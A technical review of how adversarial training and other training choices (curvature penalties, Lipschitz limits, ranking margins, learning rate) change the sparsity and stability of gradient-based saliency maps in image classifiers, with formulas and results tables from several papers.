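Adversarial training is meant to protect a model's predictions, but it also changes the model's explanations. For each training image, an attack searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the perturbed image. The attack can usually change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, which limits the perturbation's maximum norm, the size of its largest entry. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps that raise the loss and moves any pixel that passes the limit back to it.

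Networks trained this way tend to have cleaner gradient maps, with more of the attribution on fewer pixels. A short calculation explains why.

### Why the gradient becomes sparse

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at $x$. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes it by about $\nabla \ell(x) \cdot \delta$. The attacker can choose each entry of $\delta$ separately, and does best by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Each pixel then adds $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its derivative, so

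$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute values. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient. If the limit applied to the total length of the perturbation instead, the penalty would be $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's ordinary length.

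These penalties favour different models. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first feature and by 0.8 in the second, and their scores under a linear model $w \cdot x$ must differ by 1. Any weights with $w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 = 1$ satisfy this.

| What training minimises | Weights | $\ell_1$ norm | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_1$ norm | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Length | (0.61, 0.49) | 1.10 | 0.78 |

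The $\ell_1$ penalty removes the weaker feature completely, because a unit of weight adds the same penalty on either feature but achieves less on the weaker one. The penalty on length keeps both features, because a vector with two moderate weights is shorter than one with a single large weight.

A saliency map normally shows the gradient of a class score, not of the loss. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the score difference times $-(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor doesn't change the relative sizes of the entries, so a sparse loss gradient means a sparse saliency map. But at $p = 0.99$ the penalty is only a hundredth of what it would be if it applied to the score gradient, so it mainly affects images that the model classifies with less confidence.

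Adversarial training does not guarantee that gradient explanations are stable. For example, one model's score could be $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and another's the average, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The worst attack moves both features by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, which changes either score by $\varepsilon$. Both gradients have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, so adversarial training penalises the two models equally. Yet the average has the same gradient everywhere, while the gradient of the maximum, though sparser, jumps from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ where $x_1 = x_2$.

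### Gradients that resemble the image

Early work concentrated on how the maps looked. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks show structures from the image itself. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain this with a quantity they call alignment:

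$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} .$$

Alignment is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with its decision boundary at zero, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$. The gradient is $w$, so this distance equals the alignment, and an image further from the boundary has greater alignment.

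The result extends to ReLU networks without bias terms. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so $f(x) = x \cdot \nabla f(x)$. If $f$ is the difference between the score of the predicted class and the next-highest class score, the alignment equals the distance to the boundary estimated from the gradient. Biases add a term $\beta$ that is constant on each linear piece of the network. The alignment and the estimated distance can then differ by up to $|\beta| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$.

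Etmann and colleagues made networks robust by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, so the $\ell_1$ argument does not apply to these networks. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven penalty strengths. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

The link was much weaker for individual images. Within a single MNIST network, images further from the boundary had better-aligned gradients, but none of the ImageNet networks showed a visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues point out that on ImageNet the product $x \cdot \nabla f(x)$ was negative about as often as it was positive, so the median alignment only measures how widely that product varies. Coarser patches in the gradient would probably make the product vary more, whatever the patches showed, because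 neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar.

Alignment is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. For a linear model, $w$ is the correct gradient at every input, whether or not it looks like the picture. Alignment also depends on how the image is stored. Etmann and colleagues note that it changes if all pixel values shift by a constant, and that areas with a value of zero add nothing to the product, even if the model relies on those areas being empty.

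Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined the sparsity of explanations in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They wanted irrelevant features to have negligible scores, and measured this with the Gini index, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is used by economists to measure income inequality. If a share $q$ of the pixels have equal nonzero scores and the rest score zero, the index is $1 - q$. The index does not depend on scale, so shrinking a model's outputs does not change it. One of their hypotheses was that adversarial training in the maximum norm gives much sparser attributions than ordinary training with an $\ell_1$ penalty, at comparable accuracy.

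### A theorem for two-layer networks

The first-order argument shows what adversarial training penalises, but not which model it produces. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, address this for two classes and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their training objective for $n$ examples is

$$\hat R_n(f) + \varepsilon_n \widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_n(f) + \frac{\lambda_n}{2} \sum_i \big(a_i^2 + \|w_i\|^2\big) .$$

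The first term is the average loss. The quantity $\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_n$ is the farthest the output can move towards the wrong class when the input changes by at most $\varepsilon_n$, divided by $\varepsilon_n$ and averaged over the examples. The last term is weight decay on each hidden unit's incoming weights $w_i$ and outgoing weight $a_i$. If the labels are 0 and 1, the output stays between them, and the loss is the distance from output to label, then the first two terms equal the adversarial loss exactly, because the attack increases the loss by the distance the output moves. With cross-entropy loss, the objective is closely related to adversarial training but not identical to it.

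The theorem concerns what happens as the number of examples and the width of the hidden layer grow while $\varepsilon_n$ and $\lambda_n$ shrink to zero, with $\lambda_n / \varepsilon_n$ approaching a positive number $\alpha$. With probability 1, some subsequence of the best networks converges to a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} .$$

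Here $\mu$ is the data distribution, and convergence means that the average absolute difference between the outputs goes to zero. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the lowest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network can compute $f$. The theorem refers to a subsequence because several functions may attain the minimum, and the networks could alternate between them.

In the limit, then, the attack no longer reduces accuracy. It only affects which of the equally accurate functions training produces. The $\ell_1$ norm in the integral favours those with sparse gradients. For a linear classifier, the expression is $\|w\|_1 + \alpha \|w\|_2$, which is similar to the elastic net, a standard penalty for selecting features in regression.

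The semi-norm term favors stable gradients because it discourages kinks. The gradient jumps by $|a_i|\,\|w_i\|$ where hidden unit $i$ switches on, and the unit's weight-decay penalty is at least that large. The attack alone could not separate the maximum from the average, but the semi-norm does, since it is 0.71 for the average and at least 1 for the maximum. Any preference for the average's steadier gradient therefore comes from weight decay here.

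The theorem assumes that the loss changes at a bounded rate as the output changes, which holds for cross-entropy, and that constant outputs are not optimal. It also assumes that some function with a finite semi-norm achieves the lowest expected loss. Finally, the data must have a continuous density that is positive throughout a bounded region. This is a strong assumption for photographs, since most arrangements of pixels are meaningless noise.

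The attack limit must also shrink slowly enough that both $\log^{3/2}(n) / (\varepsilon_n \sqrt n)$ and $1/(\varepsilon_n \sqrt{m_n})$ go to zero, where $m_n$ is the width. Lunk and colleagues suggest $m_n = n$ and $\varepsilon_n = \lambda_n = n^{-1/3}$. With that choice, the first expression equals 5.9 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and falls below 1 only at about 25 trillion images. Real networks may come close to the theorem's limiting behavior with far fewer images, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

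It is even further from the deep networks that people use, which have many layers, train with a fixed $\varepsilon$, and may not come near the best solution. Lunk and colleagues write that no comparable framework exists yet for ordinary deep networks, although they expect the result to extend to deep residual networks.

### Does the prediction hold in practice?

Lunk and colleagues built a dataset with two features and random labels inside a central square, so that any boundary through the square is equally accurate. This let them isolate how training chooses between equally accurate functions. Networks trained against maximum-norm attacks had boundaries in the square with many horizontal and vertical stretches, where the gradient depends on a single feature. The boundaries were roughly diagonal when the attacks were instead limited by the total length of the perturbation.

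They then tested ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with five training runs per setting, and published ResNet50 models on ImageNet. As $\varepsilon$ increased, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient fell and more derivatives dropped below fixed thresholds. Uniformly shrinking the gradient would have the same effects, so the more useful measure is Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries, it is

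$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1} ,$$

which is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. It also rose with $\varepsilon$ on both datasets.

Two control experiments on CIFAR-10 support the proposed mechanism. Weight decay alone had little effect on Hoyer sparsity. Training against attacks limited by total length lowered the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient but did not make it sparser, and Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as $\varepsilon$ grew. If sparsity were a general result of robustness, this training should have produced it too.

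However, gradients after adversarial training are sparse only relative to those after ordinary training. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, the gradients' Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with Lunk and colleagues' own objective. Random Gaussian noise with 3,072 entries, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, would score about 0.21. On ImageNet, too, very few derivatives were exactly zero.

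For a photograph of a hummingbird, the adversarially trained ResNet50 models also gave sparser, more structured maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball", so a cleaner map is not necessarily evidence for the predicted class.

### Sparser maps, but are they more stable?

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity and stability together. They used LeNet (a small convolutional network) on Fashion-MNIST; a wide residual network on CIFAR-10; and ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained one version of each network with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a smoothing block.

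The block comes after the first stage of the network. It blurs each channel of the feature map with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original map. This is meant to damp fine fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. But the original map also passes through, so the block doesn't guarantee smoothness. With negative mixing weights, it could subtract the blurred copy and sharpen the map.

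Relative output stability (ROS) is the relative change in the attribution divided by the absolute change in the logits, so lower is better. The scores are averages over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

| Data and method | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Gini, with smoothing | ROS, ordinary | ROS, adversarial | ROS, with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
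| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

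Adversarial training made gradients clearly sparser on the two datasets of small images. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68, which is like going from a map in which 51% of the pixels share all the attribution equally to one in which 32% do. On ImageNette, the index rose by only 0.02, but adversarial training did not work well there. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.3% to 70.8% and raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten points.

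ROS got worse in all six rows, by 19% and 27% on Fashion-MNIST, 5% to 9% on CIFAR-10, and 5% and 1% on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training trades output-side stability for sparsity. The consistent direction is some evidence for an effect, but the smaller differences are hard to interpret without a measure of how much they vary between training runs. The smoothed CIFAR-10 network's score for integrated gradients is 4.36 in the main results and 4.16 in a later comparison of filters. That gap of 0.20 is almost as large as the 0.23 by which adversarial training worsened the score.

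Part of the trade-off may come from how ROS is calculated. Adversarial training aims to make the output change less when the input changes, and ROS divides by the change in output. If the logits move half as far after adversarial training and the attribution changes by 45% less, ROS rises by 10%, even though the explanation has become steadier. Sparsity can also raise the numerator, because ROS divides each pixel's change by its attribution. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 1 to 2, and sparse maps have more pixels near zero.

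Adversarial training improved stability on the other measure. Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that left the predicted class unchanged, then compared the saliency maps from before and after using structural similarity, which is based on brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Maps from the ordinary networks changed most on all three datasets. Adversarial training reduced the change, and smoothing reduced it further, most of all on ImageNette. This measure may be biased in the opposite direction, because two nearly blank windows can count as similar and sparse maps contain more such windows.

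### What the smoothing block recovers

For the gradient, the block recovered 65% of the lost ROS on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on ImageNette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10, where the score went from 2.55 to 2.54. That improvement of about 0.01 disappeared when the block was moved deeper into the CIFAR-10 network, which gave scores 0.23 and 0.24 above those of ordinary training, compared with 0.22 above for the adversarially trained network without any block.

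Other filters gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered ROS for the gradient to 10.01, better than ordinary training, but raised it for integrated gradients to 11.94, the worst value. On ImageNette, mean and median filters both brought ROS below that of the ordinary network. Bhusal and colleagues see local smoothing in general as the mechanism, but the Fashion-MNIST results fit that poorly because the median filter helped one explanation method and harmed the other.

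The faithfulness score below comes from ROAD, the removal test that needs no retraining. It is the average drop in the model's output, so higher is better.

| Data and method | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
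| ImageNette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training improved three of the six scores, left one unchanged and slightly lowered two. These comparisons are between different networks, and a network's output can drop faster just because it is less robust to missing pixels. Deleting random pixels from each network's input would show how much of the drop depends on the attribution.

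### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students did not know which network had produced each map. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

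| | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement, and smoothing added only 0.06 to trust. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed version as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one. Some described the adversarial maps as sharper but incomplete. The reported p-values, some below $10^{-40}$, are too small for a paired test on 65 people, so the tests must have treated each person's many ratings as independent. The preference for adversarial over ordinary maps is large enough that it would probably hold without that assumption.

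The study measures plausibility. Unlike the participants in Yeh and colleagues' test with birds and captions, the students didn't have to work out what the network relied on, so we don't know whether their greater trust was justified.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, argue that a robust network can have stable saliency maps and still rely on irrelevant background. They therefore add two penalties to adversarial training, one for saliency maps that change under attack and one for maps that differ from a reference mask of the important region. Matching the mask makes a map more plausible by design, but a separate test is needed to show whether the network relies on that region.

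### When a map shifts by one pixel

Stability scores often measure how much the highest-scoring pixels overlap before and after a perturbation. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that this is too strict. If a saliency map is a line one pixel wide and the line moves sideways by one pixel, the overlap falls from 100% to zero, although a person would hardly see the difference.

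Their alternative counts a pixel as matched if it lies within $w$ pixels of one of the top pixels in the other map. They also propose choosing top pixels that are not close together, so that one bright patch doesn't take up the whole selection. In one photograph of a flower, an attack left an overlap of 0.14 between the top 1,000 pixels. Setting $w = 2$ raised the overlap to 0.40, and also choosing spread-out pixels raised it to 0.95.

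With or without this tolerance, adversarially trained networks had steadier integrated gradients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, traffic signs and flowers. Kamath and colleagues relate this to a proof by Chalasani and colleagues that adversarial training in the maximum norm makes integrated gradients stable. On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one under random perturbations.

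| Method | Training | Overlap of top 1,000 | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | Adversarial | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | Adversarial | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

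Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets, but this does not hold for all explanation methods. On those datasets, adversarial training made the gradient less stable on all three measures. For integrated gradients, the strict overlap fell, but both tolerant scores rose slightly. DeepLIFT became much more stable on all three measures.

The tolerant scores also look better than they are. A tolerance of three pixels covers a 7-by-7 square around each top pixel. On a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares around 1,000 randomly placed pixels would cover about 62% of the image, so two unrelated scattered maps would score about 0.62. The gradient's drop from 0.79 to 0.72 is considerable when chance is that high. (Real maps are more clustered than this, which lowers the chance score.)

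### Weighing the two studies

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradient maps more stable under input noise on ImageNette, and Kamath and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. One possible reason is the number of classes, since ImageNette consists of ImageNet photographs from ten classes instead of a thousand. With more classes, the network may have to switch between features more often near each image, and each switch can change the gradient.

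The measures also cover different parts of the map. Structural similarity compares the whole map, including the nearly blank areas that adversarial training tends to enlarge, while top-pixel overlap counts only the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. A network could therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other, even with the same images and noise.

For small images, there is fairly good evidence that adversarial training makes explanations more stable when the input changes, because both studies found this with different measures and networks. For large datasets, the evidence is a single comparison of two networks, which used random noise instead of an attack on the explanation. The gain in sparsity is better supported on large datasets, since Lunk and colleagues found it on ImageNet with a measure that ignores scale. So an adversarially trained network may well have gradient maps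 that are both sparser and less stable, just as the maximum does compared with the average.

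## Which other training choices make attributions more stable?

Adversarial training is designed to protect predictions, and any stability it adds to explanations is a side effect. Other training methods target explanations directly, and researchers have found that even an ordinary setting, the learning rate, can have a large effect on their stability. The table compares four such choices.

| Training choice | What it controls | Extra cost | What researchers measured |
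| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature penalty | An approximate Hessian of the loss | Some, but less than adversarial training | Change in the attribution under attack |
| Lipschitz constant of 1 | Slope at every input | Limits on every layer | Change in the attribution after retraining |
| Ranking margin | Gaps between feature scores, and curvature | Two more backward passes per step | Share of top features that stay on top under attack |
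| High learning rate | Flatness of the loss as the weights vary | None | How far an attack turns the gradient |

### A penalty on curvature

The curvature bound suggests penalising the input Hessian during training. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, do this with a method they call smooth surface regularisation (SSR). It minimises

$$\ell(x) + \beta s\,\xi_{\max}(x),$$

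where $\ell$ is the loss and $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian. The constant $s$ brings the two terms to a similar scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Although a ReLU network's class scores have a Hessian of zero wherever it exists, the loss still has curvature because it includes the softmax. Within one linear piece of the network, its Hessian is

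$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top ,$$

a formula from Singla and colleagues. Column $k$ of $W$ is the input gradient of class $k$'s raw score, and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 image this matrix has 3,072 rows, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of a 10-by-10 matrix, so the penalty is cheap to compute.

The formula is easier to read with two classes. If $g$ is the gradient of the score difference and $p$ is now the probability of one class, then $\tilde H = p(1-p)\,g g^\top$ and

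$$\xi_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\|g\|^2 .$$

This is the squared slope, weighted by the model's uncertainty, with no term for the kinks. For example, the score differences $x_1$ and $\max(x_1, x_2)$ both have gradients of length 1, so they get the same penalty at the same $p$, although only the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ jumps. SSR is therefore closer to a penalty on sensitivity than its name suggests, and can affect the kinks only indirectly.

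Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the explanations of 500 images, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. They measured cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new attributions, so it ignores scale. Their score combines the distances at all four limits, and an attribution that turned by 90 degrees at every limit would score 3. The table shows the results for Ghorbani and colleagues' top-$k$ attack. IG-NORM is an earlier method that penalises changes in integrated gradients during training.

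| Training | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | – |
| SSR | 0.45 | 0.35 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.36 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 0.06 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR reduced the change by about 40%. IG-NORM reduced it much more, but the network trained with it misclassified half of its training images. Strengthening the SSR penalty by raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 also lowered training accuracy, from 81% to 62%, without consistently making attributions steadier.

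The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because the attacks used in training were so small. Their total length was at most 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, equivalent to changing a single pixel by a quarter of a brightness level. Wang and colleagues mention that adversarial training gave much steadier attributions when they rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1, where the same limit allows changes 255 times as large, but they leave this result out of the main comparison.

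They also tested a published ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained on ImageNet. Under the top-$k$ attack, its score was 0.31 for gradient times input and 0.18 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Kamath and colleagues had instead found that adversarial training made the gradient less stable on ImageNet, but they used random noise. An attack can find directions that random noise almost never hits, so both results could be right. Multiplying the gradient by the input may also account for part of the difference.

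### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

SSR penalises the slope at the training images. Another option is to build a network whose slope cannot exceed 1 anywhere, for example by keeping the spectral norm of every layer at or below 1 and using activations that don't stretch distances.

A constant of 1 has no special meaning here, since rescaling a network's outputs can give it any constant. Limits on each layer do more than rescaling because they apply during training and affect which function the network learns. But they don't prevent jumps in the gradient like the one in $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

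Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested such networks for stability under retraining, not under changes to the input. They split the dataset into $k$ equal parts, or folds, and trained $k$ models, each on all folds but one. For an image that model $i$ did not train on, they compared model $i$'s explanation with that of a model $j$ that did. With five folds, the two models share three quarters of their training data.

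If both models classify the image correctly, the distance $\delta$ between their explanations should be small. Mean generalizability averages it over all such pairs:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean of } \delta} ,$$

so identical explanations score 1. Relative consistency (ReCo) brings in the pairs where only one model is right. Fel and colleagues argue that two models with conflicting predictions should not have the same explanation. They look for the distance that best separates the pairs in which both models are right from the pairs in which one is wrong. They grade this threshold by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: pairs of correct models that fall below the threshold, and conflicting pairs that fall above it.

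ReCo avoids two weaknesses of MeGe. An explanation that never changes has a perfect MeGe, but its ReCo is no better than chance because no threshold can separate distances that are all zero. If $\delta$ is an ordinary distance, halving every explanation also raises MeGe but leaves ReCo unchanged. The second weakness matters for 1-Lipschitz networks because their gradients may simply be shorter.

Fel and colleagues report that 1-Lipschitz networks had higher MeGe and ReCo than common networks with similar accuracy. By contrast, Khan and colleagues' tight slope limit greatly reduced accuracy, so the effect on accuracy seems to depend heavily on how one imposes the limit. The ReCo result is more persuasive than the MeGe result because uniform shrinkage cannot produce it.

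ReCo's premise can fail, though. Suppose one model accepts an input if $x - 0.4$ is positive and another if $x - 0.6$ is positive. They disagree at $x = 0.5$, yet the gradient of the score is 1 in both. Both explanations are correct, but ReCo penalizes them for being identical.

A lower slope could plausibly make attributions more stable after retraining. In the example with two identical features, capping the slope kept the possible weights closer together. But networks built to be 1-Lipschitz also differ from common networks in architecture and training, so the comparison shows only that lower sensitivity and steadier explanations occur together. It provides no evidence about curvature.

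### Keeping the top features on top

People who read an explanation often look only at the few highest-scoring features. The size of a change in the scores doesn't determine whether the order of these features changes. If an attribution goes from $(10, 5, 1)$ to $(14, 4, 2)$, it moves by 4.2, but every feature keeps its rank. If it goes from $(1.01, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 1.01, 0)$, it moves by only 0.014, but the top feature changes.

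In 2024, Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, proposed a training method called R2ET that protects the order. It relies on the margin between two features' scores, $h_{ij}(x) = \phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)$, where $\phi$ is the input gradient of the class probability. Feature $i$ stays ahead of feature $j$ as long as the margin stays positive. If $H_i$ is row $i$ of the Hessian, a step of length $r$ changes the margin by at most $r$ times the largest value of $\|H_i - H_j\|$ along the way. So no perturbation can change the order of the two features if it is shorter than

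$$\frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|} .$$

Lower curvature shrinks the denominator, but it can also shrink the margin. The smoothed maximum $f_b$ is an example at the input $(1.01, 1)$, which is 0.0071 from the tie where the two features switch order. The second column shows how much the gradient changes when the input moves to $(1, 1.01)$.

| $b$ | Change in gradient | Margin | Fastest change in margin | Guaranteed distance |
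| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 7.1 | 0.0071 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 71 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 707 | 0.0014 |

The gradient is ten times as stable at $b = 1$ as at $b = 10$ when measured by distance, but its ranking is equally fragile at both values. This is because the margin and its rate of change are both ten times smaller at $b = 1$.

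R2ET therefore works on both quantities. It minimises

$$\ell(x) - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\, \sum_{j > k} h_{ij}(x) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\| ,$$

with the features numbered by their scores in the previous training step. The method thus preserves the order the model already has, without any view of which order would be right. The Hessian term compares gradients at two nearby points, so unlike the SSR formula it can register a kink between them. The margin term has an unusual consequence for the relation between sensitivity and stability. Doubling every gradient entry doubles every margin, so this term favours a steeper model.

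Chen and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, using an attack designed to shrink the margins between the top $k$ features and the rest without changing the prediction. The table gives the percentage of the top features that stayed in the top $k$, where $k$ is 8 for the three datasets of personal records and 50 for the others.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hessian term only | Margin term only | Both terms |
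| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (records) | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank (records) | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (records) | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ROCT (medical images) | 71.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP (graphs) | 69.4 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

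The "Hessian term only" column is the most direct evidence here that reducing curvature can steady explanations, because it adds one term to ordinary training, predictive performance stayed close on all datasets except BP, and the overlap score ignores scale. The effect was large on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ADHD. On the three sets of records, the term did not help, while the margin term alone added between 7 and 17 points. SSR, which Chen and colleagues also ran on the records, beat ordinary training on Adult but did worse on Bank and COMPAS. One would expect this if lower curvature sometimes also shrinks the margins.

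Results for individual inputs on COMPAS agree. The number of steps an attack needed to dislodge any top feature correlated at 0.89 with the average margin around the input, which Chen and colleagues call thickness, and at 0.06 with the Hessian norm. Part of the 0.89 follows from how success is defined, since the attack succeeds as soon as one margin turns negative.

How stable attributions appear also depends on the attack used to test them. On ADHD, an attack that maximised the squared distance between attributions left 81% of the ordinary network's top features in place, while the attack on the margins left only 46%. An evaluator who used only the distance attack would have thought these explanations fairly stable. On the medical images, where Chen and colleagues ranked 512 internal neurons instead of pixels, R2ET with both terms did worse than ordinary training under the distance attack,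 keeping 71% of the top neurons compared with 78%.

In Chen and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset, ordinary training kept 72% of the top features under integrated gradients, while R2ET kept 54% and every other defence also did worse than ordinary training. This contradicts their claim that R2ET and its variants have the highest overlap with every explanation method. They also compare the best of four R2ET variants with single versions of most rivals, which favours their method.

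### A higher learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can make gradient explanations more stable. They argue that a high rate keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions of the loss, and that a network whose weights are in a flat region also has low input curvature.

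A single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$ shows why a high learning rate leads training to flat regions. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$ at each step. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, and $w$ overshoots the minimum by more each time. So training can settle only where the curvature is at most $2/\eta$. Researchers call training close to this limit the edge of stability. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite a similar result by Wu and Su, which limits the sum of the eigenvalues of an approximate Hessian in the weights for networks with a squared loss.

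The step from weights to inputs uses the fact that the first layer multiplies one by the other. Write the network as $f(x) = F(\Theta x)$, and let $u$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to $\Theta x$. The gradient with respect to the weights $\Theta$ has length $\|u\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the input is $\Theta^\top u$, so

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|\Theta\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_\Theta f\| .$$

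If the weights are not too large, an output that hardly changes with them also hardly changes with the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine such terms from all layers into a number $c(x)$ and derive an upper bound on input curvature of about $2/(\eta\,c(x))$.

The argument assumes a smooth loss, a constant learning rate, training that is close to convergence, and a $c(x)$ that does not fall as the learning rate rises. The evidence for the last assumption comes from measurements on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. The main experiments use a gradually decreasing learning rate and stop training at a chosen loss.

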